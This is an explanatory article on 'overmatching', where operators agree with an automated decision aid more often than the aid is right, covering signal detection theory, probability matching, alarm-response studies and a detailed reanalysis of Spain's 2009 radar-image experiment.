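# Overmatching: when operators agree with an automated aid more often than the aid is right

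## What does it mean to overmatch an automated aid?

An automated decision aid gives a person, whom researchers call the operator, a diagnosis or recommendation and leaves the final decision to them. Examples include airport scanners that flag suspicious bags and software that marks possible tumours for radiologists. All such aids make mistakes, so the operator has to decide how often to agree with them. Overmatching means agreeing with the aid more often than it is right.

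Suppose a military analyst sees a grainy radar image for one second. An automated aid then displays a message that a target could be present, with 75% confidence. This figure is accurate, since three out of four images with this message contain a target. The analyst answers "target" or "no target" for each image, and over many images with this message answers "target" 82% of the time. These numbers come from a laboratory experiment in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (Spain, 2009), in which students played the analyst. The students averaged 82% when the images were poor and the instructions had described the aid as an expert system.

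The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the operator's final answer is the same as the aid's. Here it is 82%, while the aid's accuracy is 75%, so the analyst overmatches the aid by seven percentage points. An analyst who answered "target" to 68% of the same messages would undermatch it by seven points.

Both words imply a matching standard, under which an operator's agreement rate should equal the aid's accuracy. Spain applies this standard by defining "optimal compliance" as the aid's accuracy at each level of confidence, so the right share of "target" answers is 75% for a 75% message and 50% for a 50% message. The arithmetic doesn't require this standard, since overmatching is only a comparison of two percentages. Whether the operator has done anything wrong depends on other facts, above all how much the operator can discern without the aid.

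### Hits, misses and the evidence an observer demands

A yes/no question about a target has four possible outcomes. If a target is there, the observer either reports it (a hit) or doesn't (a miss). If there is none, the observer either reports one (a false alarm) or says there is nothing (a correct rejection). The aid's answers have the same four possible outcomes.

The number of correct answers depends on both sensitivity and the response criterion, which signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such tasks, measures separately. Sensitivity is how well an observer tells images with a target from images without one. The response criterion is how much evidence the observer needs before saying "target". Researchers calculate both from the hit rate and the false alarm rate, after converting each to a z-score (a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations). Sensitivity,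 written d', is the z-score of the hit rate minus that of the false alarm rate, and a value of zero means the observer does no better than guessing. The criterion, written c, is the average of the two z-scores with the sign reversed. A negative c means the observer is biased toward saying "target".

Here are three invented observers, each of whom judges 100 images with a target and 100 without, and has no aid.

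| Observer | Hits | False alarms | Correct, of 200 | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80 | 20 | 160 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Lenient | 91 | 37 | 154 | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| Guessing | 60 | 60 | 100 | 0 | −0.25 |

The neutral and lenient observers see equally well, but the lenient one needs less evidence to report a target and therefore finds eleven more targets and raises seventeen more false alarms.

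These two observers now see 100 images that carry the aid's 75% message, 75 with a target and 25 without. If their hit and false alarm rates stay the same, the neutral observer says "target" to 60 of the 75 and 5 of the 25, an agreement rate of 65%. The lenient observer says it to about 68 and 9, a rate of roughly 78%. So a shift of criterion, with no change in eyesight, is enough to turn an undermatcher into an overmatcher. In this example, the shift also improves accuracy. The lenient observer gets 84 of the 100 right and the neutral one 80, because most images with this message contain a target, so it helps to say "target" more readily.

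### Which accuracy, and which kind of agreement?

Many aids give an alarm when they detect something and stay silent (or give an "all clear") when they do not. Researchers therefore divide agreement into compliance, which is acting on an alarm, and reliance, which is acting on silence or an "all clear". The distinction matters because an aid's alarms and all-clears are seldom equally accurate.

For *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 university students steer a simulated drone while also watching photographs for human figures, with help from an aid that signalled "danger" or "safe". Over 100 trials the aid produced 21 hits, 9 false alarms, 59 correct rejections and 11 misses, so it was right 80% of the time. But its "danger" signals were right only 70% of the time (21 of 30), while its "safe" signals were right 84% of the time (59 of 70). A student who agreed with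 80% of each kind of signal would match the aid's overall accuracy, but would overmatch the "danger" signals and undermatch the "safe" ones.

For alarms, the accuracy to compare with compliance is the share of alarms that are true, called the positive predictive value. It is easy to confuse with the hit rate, which is the share of real threats that trigger an alarm. The aid in this experiment caught 21 of 32 real threats, a hit rate of 66%, but an operator who has just heard an alarm needs to know how likely it is that there is a threat. From here on, "aid accuracy" means the share of the aid's outputs of a given kind that are correct.

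### The same agreement rate on different cases

Even when compared with the appropriate accuracy figure, an agreement rate doesn't show whether the operator agreed on the right cases. Suppose the aid displays "target" 100 times and is right 75 times, and three operators each accept 80 of those messages.

| Operator | True messages accepted, of 75 | False messages accepted, of 25 | Agreement rate | Correct answers |
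|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 75 | 5 | 80% | 95% |
| Random | 60 | 20 | 80% | 65% |
| Misled | 55 | 25 | 80% | 55% |

All three overmatch by five points. The discerning operator catches most of the aid's errors and does far better than the aid alone. The random operator accepts four in five messages regardless of the image. The misled operator accepts every false message and rejects 20 true ones, which might happen if whatever fools the aid, such as a rock shaped like a tank, also fools the person. Each false message that replaces a true one among the 80 accepted reduces the number of correct answers by two, because the operator accepts an error and rejects a true message. Operators with the same agreement rate can therefore be correct as much as 95% of the time or as little as 55%.

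Overmatching by itself proves little more than a minimum number of errors. Someone who accepts 80 of 100 messages when 75 are true must have accepted at least five false ones. Exact matching guarantees even less. An operator who accepts 75 could be right every time or only half the time. An operator who accepts all 100 overmatches by 25 points, the most this aid allows, but still gets 75 right and comfortably beats the random operator.

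The agreement rate has the same limit in research on AI advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI recommendations, eight of which reported the agreement rate under the name "agreement fraction". They conclude that this measure does not capture whether people's reliance was appropriate, because it ignores whether the advice people took was correct. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation. It formally distinguishes between the loss caused by following at the wrong rate and the loss caused by failing to tell cases apart. In these terms, the three operators in the table have identical reliance and differ only in how well they tell cases apart.

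Agreement also does not show that the aid had any influence. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a plain count of agreements mixes cases in which people followed the AI with cases in which they would have given the same answer anyway. Researchers can help separate these cases by asking for an answer both before and after the advice and counting how often people switch. Most of the experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis collect answers this way. Spain's participants answered only once, after the aid's message, so it is impossible to tell whether the message or the image produced any single "target" answer. The experiment also included images without advice and a group that never had the aid, which allow a comparison of averages but not of individual decisions.

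### Trust, automation bias and overreliance

Agreement with an aid is behaviour, while trust is an attitude, an expectation that the aid will help in an uncertain situation. Writers on automation often infer trust from agreement. Spain measured the two separately, asking participants to rate their trust in the diagnosis from 1 to 5 after each aided image and counting their "target" answers. Raees and Papangelis note that a person may have to depend on a system they have little faith in, and Ibrahim and colleagues add that people also follow advice to save time or lighten their workload. An agreement rate of 82% is therefore weak evidence about what the analyst thinks of the aid.

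Automation bias also differs from overmatching. It is a way of deciding in which a person uses the aid's output in place of their own checking, and so lets its errors through. It can produce overmatching, and Spain remarks that the false alarms in the experiment resembled automation bias. But an analyst might also overmatch without skipping any checking, by studying every image carefully, making out nothing in the noise, and agreeing with each message because it is probably right. Conversely, an operator who accepts 70 of 100 messages from a 75% accurate aid without reading them, and dismisses the other 30 because the shift is ending, undermatches the aid despite having checked nothing.

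Overreliance is the closest term, but unlike overmatching, it implies that people agreed when they should not have. The usual definition applies case by case. Ibrahim and colleagues describe overreliance as adopting a system's output when the output is wrong, or delegating to the system when that is undesirable. Researchers do not quite agree on which cases to count. Suppose the analyst would have said "target" anyway, the aid wrongly displays "target", and the final answer is "target". Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, this is overreliance because the person accepted wrong advice. Under a newer view, which they credit to Schemmer and colleagues, it is not, because the advice did not change the answer. Under this view, people overrely only when they start with the right answer and give it up for the aid's wrong one.

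Neither version is equivalent to overmatching. Suppose an operator accepts 70 of 100 messages, including all 25 false ones. The operator undermatches the aid, which was right 75 times, but on the traditional view overrelies on it every time it is wrong. An overmatcher must have accepted some wrong outputs, so on the traditional view overmatching always involves some overreliance. However, that judgment is made in hindsight. If the operator could not tell false messages from true ones, accepting a false one was a reasonable bet, and the agreement rate alone cannot show that it was excessive.

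### A rare word with older meanings

Few researchers on automation use the word "overmatching", so a search for it alone would miss most of the studies that bear directly on the question. Even Spain more often writes that participants "over-complied". Schuler and Yang speak of "extreme use" when a person follows more than 90% of the aid's signals without checking. Only 70% of their alarms were true, so anyone who did this with the alarms was overmatching them, but Schuler and Yang call the strategy logical for an aid of that quality. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017), which tested people with an aid that was right 93% of the time, refers to operators who use aids in a suboptimal way. Researchers who study AI advice prefer the term "overreliance".

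The word itself is older than any of this and belongs chiefly to the study of animal choice. In the 1960s and 1970s psychologists who let animals choose between two sources of food found that the share of choices an animal gave to one source tended to equal the share of rewards it got there. This regularity is Herrnstein's matching law. Baum (1979), in *Matching, undermatching, and overmatching in studies of choice*, fitted a more general version to 103 sets of data:

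log(B₁/B₂) = a · log(r₁/r₂) + log b

B₁ and B₂ are the responses to the two options (or the time spent on them), r₁ and r₂ are the reward rates obtained from them, and b measures any constant preference for one side. If the slope a equals 1 and there is no such preference, the animal matches. A slope above 1 is overmatching, and a slope below 1 is undermatching. With three quarters of the rewards on one side, a slope of 1.2 gives that side about 79% of the choices, and a slope of 0.8 gives it about 71%. Baum found that the best-fitting slope often differed from 1.

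This resembles the analyst's 82% against 75%, but it measures something else. The animal has no adviser, and the rewards in the equation are the ones its own choices have earned. The two definitions can also classify the same behavior in opposite ways. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward*, a study of mice and monkeys, defines overmatching as an exaggerated preference for the richer option. When an option yields less than half the rewards, an overmatching animal therefore chooses it less often than its share of rewards. In Spain's experiment, the aid's message always stated that a target could be present, and only the confidence varied. A participant who answered "target" to 35% of the messages with 25% confidence would count as over-complying, but as undermatching by the animal researchers' definition.

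The third sense comes from experiments on human guessing. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, describe a choice between two buttons, one of which pays off on 70% of trials and the other on the remaining 30%. A person who presses the better button 70% of the time, which is called probability matching, wins on 58% of trials (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A person who maximizes, pressing it every time, wins on 70%. Overmatching means pressing the better button more than 70% of the time but not always. Pressing it on 80% of trials, for instance, wins on 62%. Overmatching in this sense is better than matching but worse than maximizing. Someone who always presses the better button is no longer overmatching, whereas an operator who accepts every message from a 75% accurate aid is overmatching as much as possible in the sense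 used for automated aids.

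## Why do people match their answers to an aid's accuracy?

Psychologists have studied probability matching since the 1950s, mostly in guessing experiments unrelated to automation. Participants repeatedly predict which of two things will happen next. *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception* gives the example of a green light that comes on in 70% of trials and a blue light that comes on in the other 30%. Many people say "green" about 70% of the time, even when the order is random.

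The odds are the same as with Saldana's two buttons, so matching is again right 58% of the time and maximizing 70%. Each "blue" swaps a 70% chance of being right for a 30% chance. In general, if an outcome has probability p, and a person with no other clue picks it on a share r of trials, the share of correct predictions is

rp + (1 − r)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + r(2p − 1)

This rises steadily with r when p is above one half, peaking at r = 1, and it peaks at r = 0 when p is below one half, so setting r equal to p has no particular advantage.

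### Why people don't just pick the likelier outcome

One explanation is that people are looking for a pattern. Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017), in *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, fitted a learning model to the choices of 84 young adults in a 70/30 task. They estimated that 85% of the participants searched for patterns, believing that each outcome depended on the one or two before it. Saldana and colleagues found that people maximized more when they had three options, which makes a pattern harder to look for, and that baboons maximized even with two.

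Feher da Silva and colleagues estimate, though, that pattern search lowers performance by only 6%, compared with 19% for exploration (trying the other option to see what happens) and 13% for recency (giving too much weight to the latest outcomes). Recency alone can produce matching. Someone who always predicts whatever happened last time will say "green" as often as the green light comes on. Relying on the last three outcomes can produce overmatching. If an aid is right 70% of the time and an operator follows it whenever it was right on at least two of the last three occasions, the operator will follow it 78% of the time. This can only happen where operators find out afterwards whether the aid was right.

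People also match when there is no sequence to study. Participants in *Probability matching and statistical naïveté* (Barlow, Doan and colleagues, 2025) advised a fictional contestant who had to guess ten spins of a wheel with seven green sections and three purple ones. When they typed in how many times the contestant should choose each colour, 62% answered six, seven or eight greens, and 19% answered nine or ten. On a popular account, people who match have replaced a hard question (how often should I say green?) with an easy one (how often will green come up?) and never corrected their answer. Experiments by Koehler and James, which Barlow and colleagues review, support this account, since more people choose to maximize when the experimenter describes both matching and maximizing.

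But many matchers may not know that maximizing would get more guesses right. Barlow and colleagues also asked how many of the ten guesses each strategy would get right on average. In their first experiment, the matchers expected 5.9 from matching and 6.0 from maximizing, while the maximizers expected 5.2 and 6.9. The true figures are 5.8 and 7, so the matchers were nearly right about matching but underestimated maximizing by about one guess. In a later experiment, more people maximized when they saw the strategies and estimated their payoffs beforehand, but matching was still the most common choice.

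Participants may also have too little at stake to bother. Larger rewards and longer training improve accuracy, according to research that Feher da Silva and colleagues cite. When Saldana and colleagues paid people for each correct prediction, participants picked the better option about 70% of the time at first, and clearly more often by halfway through 240 trials. Money doesn't eliminate matching, however. In *To maximize or randomize?*, Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021) found strong evidence of it in a guessing game with real payoffs.

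An automated aid is probably more like the wheel than the lights. An operator who reads "75% confidence" doesn't need to learn the number from experience, and the easy answer is to say "target" three times out of four.

### From lights to alarms

An alarm that the operator cannot check poses the same problem as the lights, with "respond" and "ignore" in place of green and blue. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had 138 undergraduates work on a demanding main task while responding to alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched, responding about as often as they could expect the alarms to be true. The rest used an all-or-none strategy. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the dissertation behind the paper, Bliss (1993) reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty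 of the main task also had modest effects on response rates.

Later experiments complicate the 90% figure. In the first experiment of *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged faulty containers. The alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and also went off for 40% of good ones. The researchers kept these rates fixed and varied the share of containers that were faulty from about 5% to about 82%, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%. The students practised with feedback and then saw the exact figures, but they could not check whether an alarm was true.

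Most individuals were not matching, even though the average response rate looked like almost perfect matching where half the alarms or fewer were true. Of the 56 students, 35 either answered at least 90% of alarms or ignored at least 90%, and the averages combined these students with others who answered some alarms and not others. Schuler and Yang found the same pattern in their drone task. The share of "danger" signals that participants accepted without looking at the photographs rose from 29% in the first quarter of the experiment to 54% in the last, apparently approaching the aid's 70% accuracy. But by the last quarter, 31 of the 41 participants were accepting either more than 90% of these signals unchecked or fewer than 10%. An average close to the aid's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that anyone is matching, and an average above it may not describe any individual overmatcher.

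Manzey and colleagues found less matching than they expected. Their result may differ from the 1995 one partly because their students knew the alarm's exact accuracy and won or lost two points with every decision, which makes the better policy easier to see. When 70% of alarms are true, responding to all of them earns an average of 0.8 points per alarm, while matching earns 0.32.

The students who did mix their responses were the closest to matchers in the experiment, and they tended to overmatch. The second column below gives the share of alarms they answered. The other figures follow from the formula above if we assume that these students could not tell true alarms from false ones.

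| True alarms | Alarms answered | Correct at that rate | Correct if matching | Correct if maximizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 74% | 82% | 90% |
| 30% | 47% | 51% | 58% | 70% |
| 50% | 66% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% | 64% | 58% | 70% |

Each row is based on a handful of people, and the gap in the 30% row could be chance. The 10% row is even weaker evidence, because anyone who answered a tenth of the alarms or fewer counted as an all-or-none responder, so the average of the rest had to be above 10%. The 50% and 70% rows don't have this problem. Manzey and colleagues note that Bliss and colleagues reported a similar tendency to over-respond. They suggest this happens because people are reluctant to ignore an alarm. Answering some alarms is a compromise between that reluctance and the demands of the other task.

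### What matching would mean on a hospital ward

An alarm's accuracy depends heavily on how rare the emergency is, so a matcher may ignore nearly all the alarms from a good detector. In a 2015 theoretical model of alarms for low systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading), clinicians who match respond to only 8.6% of alarms when the threshold is 90 mm Hg. Unless they can guess which alarms are genuine before responding, they also respond to only 8.6% of the genuine ones.

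With clinicians who behave like this, the best threshold in the model is only 77 mm Hg. A lower threshold produces fewer alarms, but a larger share of them are true, so a matcher responds to them more often. The drawback is that the patient is in a worse state when the alarm sounds. These results are calculated rather than observed in clinicians, and the chemical plant experiment gives some reason to doubt that individuals would match so closely.

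The example also shows the limits of counting correct answers. When only 8.6% of alarms are true, ignoring every alarm is right most often, but no hospital would want that policy. Answering every alarm is better if a missed emergency is more than about 11 times as bad as a wasted trip to the bedside. Matching leaves over 90% of emergencies unattended and is never the best of the three policies, however bad a missed emergency is compared with a wasted trip.

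### When operators can check the alarm

A nurse on a ward can check an alarm by looking at the patient. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students find out for certain whether an alarm was true, which took them away from their other task for about eight seconds. The students checked most alarms in every condition except the one where 90% were true, where they mostly accepted the alarm without checking. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, no one ignored nearly all of them, though many had in the first experiment. Students made the best decisions in this condition. They were right about 98% of the alarms, because they checked them, but right about only 82% when 70% of alarms were true.

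Checking alarms left students less time for the other task. In the three conditions where no more than half the alarms were true, they completed about 61 items of that task, against 75 in the first experiment. Accepting an alarm without checking carries a 10% risk of error when 90% of alarms are true, and so does ignoring one when 10% are true. Most students took the first risk but hardly any took the second, although the experiment penalized both errors equally. This fits the idea that people dislike ignoring alarms, which would push them towards overmatching.

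In a third experiment, nearly doubling the time a check took, to about 14 seconds, had little effect on the pattern. In the fourth, adding workload from another task did affect it. Schuler (2024) combined results from many such studies in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* and found that for every ten-point increase in alarm accuracy, unchecked compliance rose by about seven points and checking fell by about five.

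Being able to check the alarms also affects how many people respond to all of them or none. In 2003, Bliss reviewed his own experiments, in which 50 to 75% of the alarms were true. According to Manzey and colleagues, between 0 and 12% of participants responded this way when they could check the alarms, and up to 52% did when they could not.

An agreement rate also means something different when operators can check the alarms. An operator who checks every alarm and always learns the truth will accept all the true ones and no others. If 70% of alarms are true, this operator agrees with 70% of them, as a matcher does, but gets every answer right, while the matcher gets 58% right. If the operator checks only 80 of every 100 alarms and accepts the other 20 unseen, the agreement rate rises to 76% and the share of correct answers falls to 94%. The six points of overmatching are six false alarms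 that a check would have caught. Whether skipping those checks was a mistake depends on what the operator did with the time saved.

### Why matching is the baseline

Matching is a natural baseline for overmatching because people roughly match, at least as groups. Their response rates rise and fall with the alarm's accuracy, so a group that agrees much more often than the aid is right stands out. Matching is not always the best policy, however. An agreement rate equal to the aid's accuracy is ideal for an operator who can tell every true output from every false one. An operator who cannot tell them apart at all would do better by maximizing, unless the aid is right exactly half the time, when every rate does equally well.

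If both kinds of error are equally bad, overmatching helps that second operator when the aid is right more than half the time and hurts when it is right less than half the time. The students who answered 84% of alarms when 70% were true would have been right more often than if they had matched, and would have done best by answering every alarm. Those who answered 47% when only 30% were true would have been right less often than matchers. Most operators of real aids know something but not everything, so their best rate also depends on how much they can see for themselves.

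## Which experiment reported overmatching, and what did it find?

The 82% figure comes from Spain's doctoral research at Old Dominion University. The experiment varied how well students could see a target and what they believed about the aid, but kept the aid's accuracy constant. Spain set out to study trust, and overmatching was a side result. The abstract does not mention it, and the comparison of agreement with accuracy appears among the exploratory analyses.

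### A one-second look at a noisy image

Spain recruited 115 undergraduates, who took part for extra course credit, and excluded nine who gave the same answer to every image. Of the remaining 106, 80 worked with an aid and 26 were a control group without one.

Each student judged 192 simulated radar images, about half of which contained an enemy soldier, tank or Humvee. Enemies always faced left and friendly objects faced right, so students had to see which way an object faced to tell whether it was an enemy. The aid's message appeared only after the image had gone, so students could not use it to decide where to look, or look again to check it.

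To make the task harder, Spain added random pixel noise to the images, at a software setting of 100% for half of them and 200% for the other half. Even the "clear" images, those at 100%, were noisy. Students judged all the images of one quality before starting the other.

The messages differed only in the aid's confidence, which was 75, 50 or 25%. At each level of image quality, a student saw 24 images with each of these messages and 24 with no message. Targets were present in 18 of the 24 images with a 75% message, 12 with a 50% message, 6 with a 25% message and 12 with no message. The percentages were therefore accurate, but students could not learn this from the written instructions, which defined 75% as "considerable evidence" of a target, 50% as "variable evidence" and 25% as "little evidence". Students could assume the percentages were accurate or learn the real rates from the feedback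 after each answer.

Half of the aided students read that their aid, Super Contrast Detector, came from the country's top military research firm, had an extensive database and was already in use in the Middle East. The other half read that theirs, Contrast Detector, came from a small technical college, had a limited database and fell short of military standards. Apart from these descriptions, the "expert" and "novice" aids were identical. Students had to answer questions about the description correctly before they could start. Before the first image, students with the expert aid rated their trust in it at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, while those with the novice aid rated theirs at 3.6.

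Students began with 100 points, gained one for each correct answer and lost one for each error, whether a missed target or a false alarm.

### How often did students answer "target"?

These are the average shares of messages to which Spain's students answered "target":

| Aid's confidence (and true target rate) | Clear, novice aid | Clear, expert aid | Poor, novice aid | Poor, expert aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
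| 75% | 68% | 73% | about 77% | 82% |
| 50% | 48% | 51% | 51% | 64% |
| 25% | 30% | 37% | 39% | 41% |

For poor images, the dissertation's table of means does not match its text or its graph of agreement against accuracy. For the expert aid at 75% confidence, the table has 64% where the text has 82%. The table's entries seem to have slipped by one column, since its 64% and 41% are the text's figures for 50% and 25% confidence. The figures above follow the text wherever it has them. For the novice aid on poor images, the lower two figures come from moving the slipped entries back. The 77% is an estimate from the text's overall averages of 75% for all messages with 75% confidence and 52% for all messages from the novice aid. The text also has two figures for the expert aid at 25% confidence on clear images, 37% and 41%, but the 41% almost certainly belongs to the poor images.

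Across both aids and both kinds of image, students answered "target" to 75% of the messages with 75% confidence, 54% of those with 50% and 36% of those with 25%. Overall, they came close to matching at the upper two levels. The overmatching at those levels is concentrated in one column of the table, where the images were poor and the students believed they had an expert aid.

The excess is small in absolute terms. Someone who agrees with 82% of 24 messages answers "target" almost 20 times, when 18 of the images contain one. At 50% confidence, the expert aid's users answered "target" about 15 times on poor images, when 12 times would have matched how often the aid was right.

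A planned analysis supports the general pattern. The effect of confidence and image quality on compliance depended on how Spain had described the aid (p = .026). With the expert aid, students complied more on poor images than on clear ones when confidence was 75% or 50%, but not reliably more when it was 25%. With the novice aid, the effect of confidence did not differ reliably between poor and clear images.

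The comparison with the aid's accuracy is weaker evidence, because Spain had not predicted it. Spain tested whether averages from the table above differed from the true target rate. Students overmatched the expert aid on poor images at 75% confidence (p = .010) and at 50% (p = .001), undermatched the novice aid on clear images at 75% (p = .010), and exceeded the target rate at 25% in every condition. The table has twelve averages, and testing more of them makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. Spain mentions no correction for this. A common correction for twelve tests would require a p-value below about .004. The overmatching at 50% confidence (the 64% figure) meets that threshold but the overmatching at 75% (the 82% figure) does not, so the result at 50% is more secure.

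Compliance also changed over time, which the averages don't show. Spain divided the trials into three sessions, apparently successive thirds of the images of each quality. On clear images, compliance with the 75% messages was 74% and 75% in the first two sessions, then fell to 63% in the third, so students ended up undermatching these messages by 12 points. Compliance with the 50% messages fell from 55% to 50% and then 44%, and compliance with the 25% messages had dropped from 36% to 28% by the second session. The decline depended significantly on the aid's confidence only for clear images.

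Spain had expected students to abandon the expert aid faster than the novice one. In an earlier luggage-screening experiment, which the dissertation reviews, people complied more with an expert aid at first but more with a novice one by the end. With the radar images, however, the expert aid kept its advantage throughout.

### More agreement without more trust

Greater trust does not seem to explain why students agreed with the expert aid more often on poor images. Across both aids, the average trust rating on the five-point scale was 2.78 on clear images and 2.63 on poor ones. The drop was statistically significant but slight, and a longer questionnaire at the end of each half of the experiment showed no effect of image quality, so the safest conclusion is that trust did not rise.

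Describing the aid as an expert rather than a novice, in contrast, raised both trust and compliance. Students rated their trust in the expert aid's diagnoses at 2.92 on average, compared with 2.50 for the novice aid's. They answered "target" to 58% of the expert aid's messages and 52% of the novice aid's.

Trust and compliance also changed differently as the aid's confidence fell. Average trust was 3.07 for 75% messages, 2.57 for 50% messages and 2.49 for 25% messages, with no reliable difference between the last two. Yet students answered "target" much less often at 25% than at 50%. Many wrote afterwards that they had relied only on the 75% messages because they thought the others were wrong, but their answers followed the lower percentages too.

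The question may explain part of this mismatch. "Do you trust the system's diagnosis?" is hard to answer when the diagnosis is that a target could be present, with 25% confidence. A student who took the message as good evidence that there was no target might have answered either way. Spain adds that some students may have been rating the aid in general rather than the particular message.

### False alarms and sensitivity

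Among aided students, the false alarm rate rose from 42% on clear images to 55% on poor ones. It was 51% with the expert aid and 45% with the novice aid. It also rose with the aid's confidence, from 36% at the lowest level to 48% and then 63%. The control group judged images with the same target rates but saw no messages, and its false alarm rate stayed steady.

*Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* (1994) had earlier reported a similar effect. People were more likely to accept a computer's wrong diagnosis when it displayed higher confidence, and they also examined fewer pieces of information. The students in Spain's experiment had nothing else to examine, and the image vanished before they learned how confident the aid was, so a high confidence figure could change their answer but not how carefully they had looked at that image.

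The 75% message produced fewer false alarms than the 25% message, even though its false-alarm rate was higher. Only 6 of the 24 images with a 75% message had no target, so a rate of 63% amounts to about four false alarms. With a 25% message, 18 images had no target, so a rate of 36% amounts to between six and seven.

Spain also found that the aid did not improve sensitivity. Aided students had an average d' of 0.29 and the control group 0.31. But this comparison could hardly have shown a benefit, because the 0.29 appears to be an average of scores calculated separately at each confidence level. All the images at one level carry the same message, so the message cannot help students tell those images apart, and the score depends only on what the students saw. The aid told students which images were more likely to contain a target, and they used this information, answering "target" more often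 at 75% confidence and less often at 25%. That should have earned them points, but a sensitivity score for a single level does not measure that gain.

The sensitivity scores show how little the students could see. On clear images the average d' was 0.79 at 25% confidence, 0.64 at 50% and 0.45 at 75%. On poor images the table's averages all lie between −0.10 and 0.06, no better than guessing, whichever columns they belong to. Sensitivity rose with confidence on poor images and fell on clear ones, so Spain concluded that confidence information helped on poor images and did harm on clear ones. But the rise is tiny, and each student's sensitivity score at 75% confidence depends on only six images without a target. Students finished with about 127 points on the clear images and 109 on the poor ones, and the aid's description made no reliable difference to the points they earned.

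### A shorter report with 41 students

In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) described an experiment with nearly the same design and 41 students at the same university. Bliss, who had led the 1995 alarm experiment, was Spain's doctoral adviser. A technical group of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society judged the paper third best in the nation that summer, according to Old Dominion University's *Automation Trust Research Nets Winning Paper for Spain, Bliss*.

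The paper's results resemble the dissertation's. On poor images with 75% confidence, users of the expert aid answered "target" to an average of 20.3 of 24 messages (85%), and users of the novice aid to 17.8 (74%), a difference with p = .05. At 50% confidence, the figures were 66% and 53%. At 25%, the novice aid's users gave slightly more "target" answers than the expert aid's, though the difference could be due to chance. On clear images, the description had no reliable effect. The 85% figure is ten percentage points above the true target rate, though Spain and Bliss did not compare compliance with accuracy.

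At 75% confidence on poor images, the false alarm rate was 87% with the expert aid and 74% with the novice aid. This difference was not statistically significant (p = .09), and with only six target-free images per student, it is less than one extra false alarm per student. At 50% confidence, the difference was significant. The paper reports rates of 68% with the expert aid and 58% with the novice aid, but it also gives 58% as the average for both groups together. The true rate with the novice aid must therefore be lower, probably just under 50%.

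The two reports do not amount to an independent replication. Both date from 2009 and share a laboratory, a task and the names of the two aids. Neither states whether the paper's 41 students were among the dissertation's 115. If they were, the paper is an early analysis of part of the dissertation's data.

### Agreement or a leaning towards "yes"?

A more basic problem with both reports is that the aid never displayed "no target", so students could comply with it only by answering "target". The data would therefore look the same whether a student deferred to the aid too readily or was inclined to answer "target" anyway.

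The difficulty is clearest at 25% confidence, where every average was above the standard. A message that a target is only 25% likely is a reason to answer "no target". Someone who answers "target" to 41% of these messages is following the aid too little, but the dissertation counts this as over-complying. According to Spain, the control group, who never saw an aid, reported a target about half the time, whatever the true rate. That put them about 25 points over the standard on the images where one in four had a target. The aided students came closer to the standard because the messages made them answer "target" less.

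At 75% confidence, comparison with the control group supports a real effect of the aid, because a general inclination to answer "target" could not by itself raise the rate from about 50% to 82%. That inclination could, however, account for the last few percentage points, which are the difference between matching and overmatching.

There is some evidence for such an inclination. On images without a message, the students in Spain and Bliss's paper had a false alarm rate of 36% when the image was clear and 57% when it was poor. Part of that rise comes from poor visibility, because an unbiased observer who can see nothing will report a target in half of the empty images. But a rate above 50% suggests a mild leaning towards "target" even without advice. When the same students had a neutral message, with 50% confidence, their rate on poor images was 58% averaged over the two aids, one point higher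 than without a message.

Noise alone would not explain why the aid's description affected how often students answered "target". On poor images at 50% confidence, the dissertation's students saw the same kind of image and the same message, but those with the expert aid answered "target" 64% of the time and those with the novice aid 51%. It would also be odd for a leaning caused by noise alone to disappear at 25% confidence. Among users of the expert aid, the response criterion c became more lenient on poor images at 75% confidence (from −0.49 to −0.75) and at 50% (from −0.02 to −0.35), but barely changed at 25% (from 0.24 to 0.21).

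The expert description may still have made students more willing to report targets in general, including on images with no message. Neither report includes a test of this, though both experiments collected the answers needed for one.

An aid that sometimes displays "no target" would separate the two explanations better. Schuler and Yang's drone aid, which signals "danger" or "safe", is one example. A tendency to report threats would raise agreement with "danger" and lower it with "safe", whereas too much deference to the aid would raise both. Another option is to have people accept or reject labels that vary from image to image, as Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021) did in *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*. Their 74 participants worked with a real image classifier, and half of the trials used cropped and blurred pictures. Trust depended mainly on whether the label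 was correct, but image quality also affected it. Displaying the classifier's confidence did not appear to improve trust. The experiment resembles Spain's but does not replicate it, because it did not compare expert and novice descriptions.

### Which people do the averages describe?

Spain writes that many students matched their answers to the aid's accuracy, but the evidence is a set of group averages, which can mislead, as they did in the chemical plant experiment. The students who used the expert aid on poor images averaged 82% with a standard deviation of 16 points, so some of them probably undermatched the same messages that the group overmatched. Some of the nine discarded students may have been extreme overmatchers, but Spain does not report how many always answered "target" and how many always answered "no target".

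The students also had little at stake. Spain concedes that winning and losing points is nothing like a soldier's decision whether to fire on an object in a radar image, and suggests that students may have answered "target" freely because errors had little consequence.

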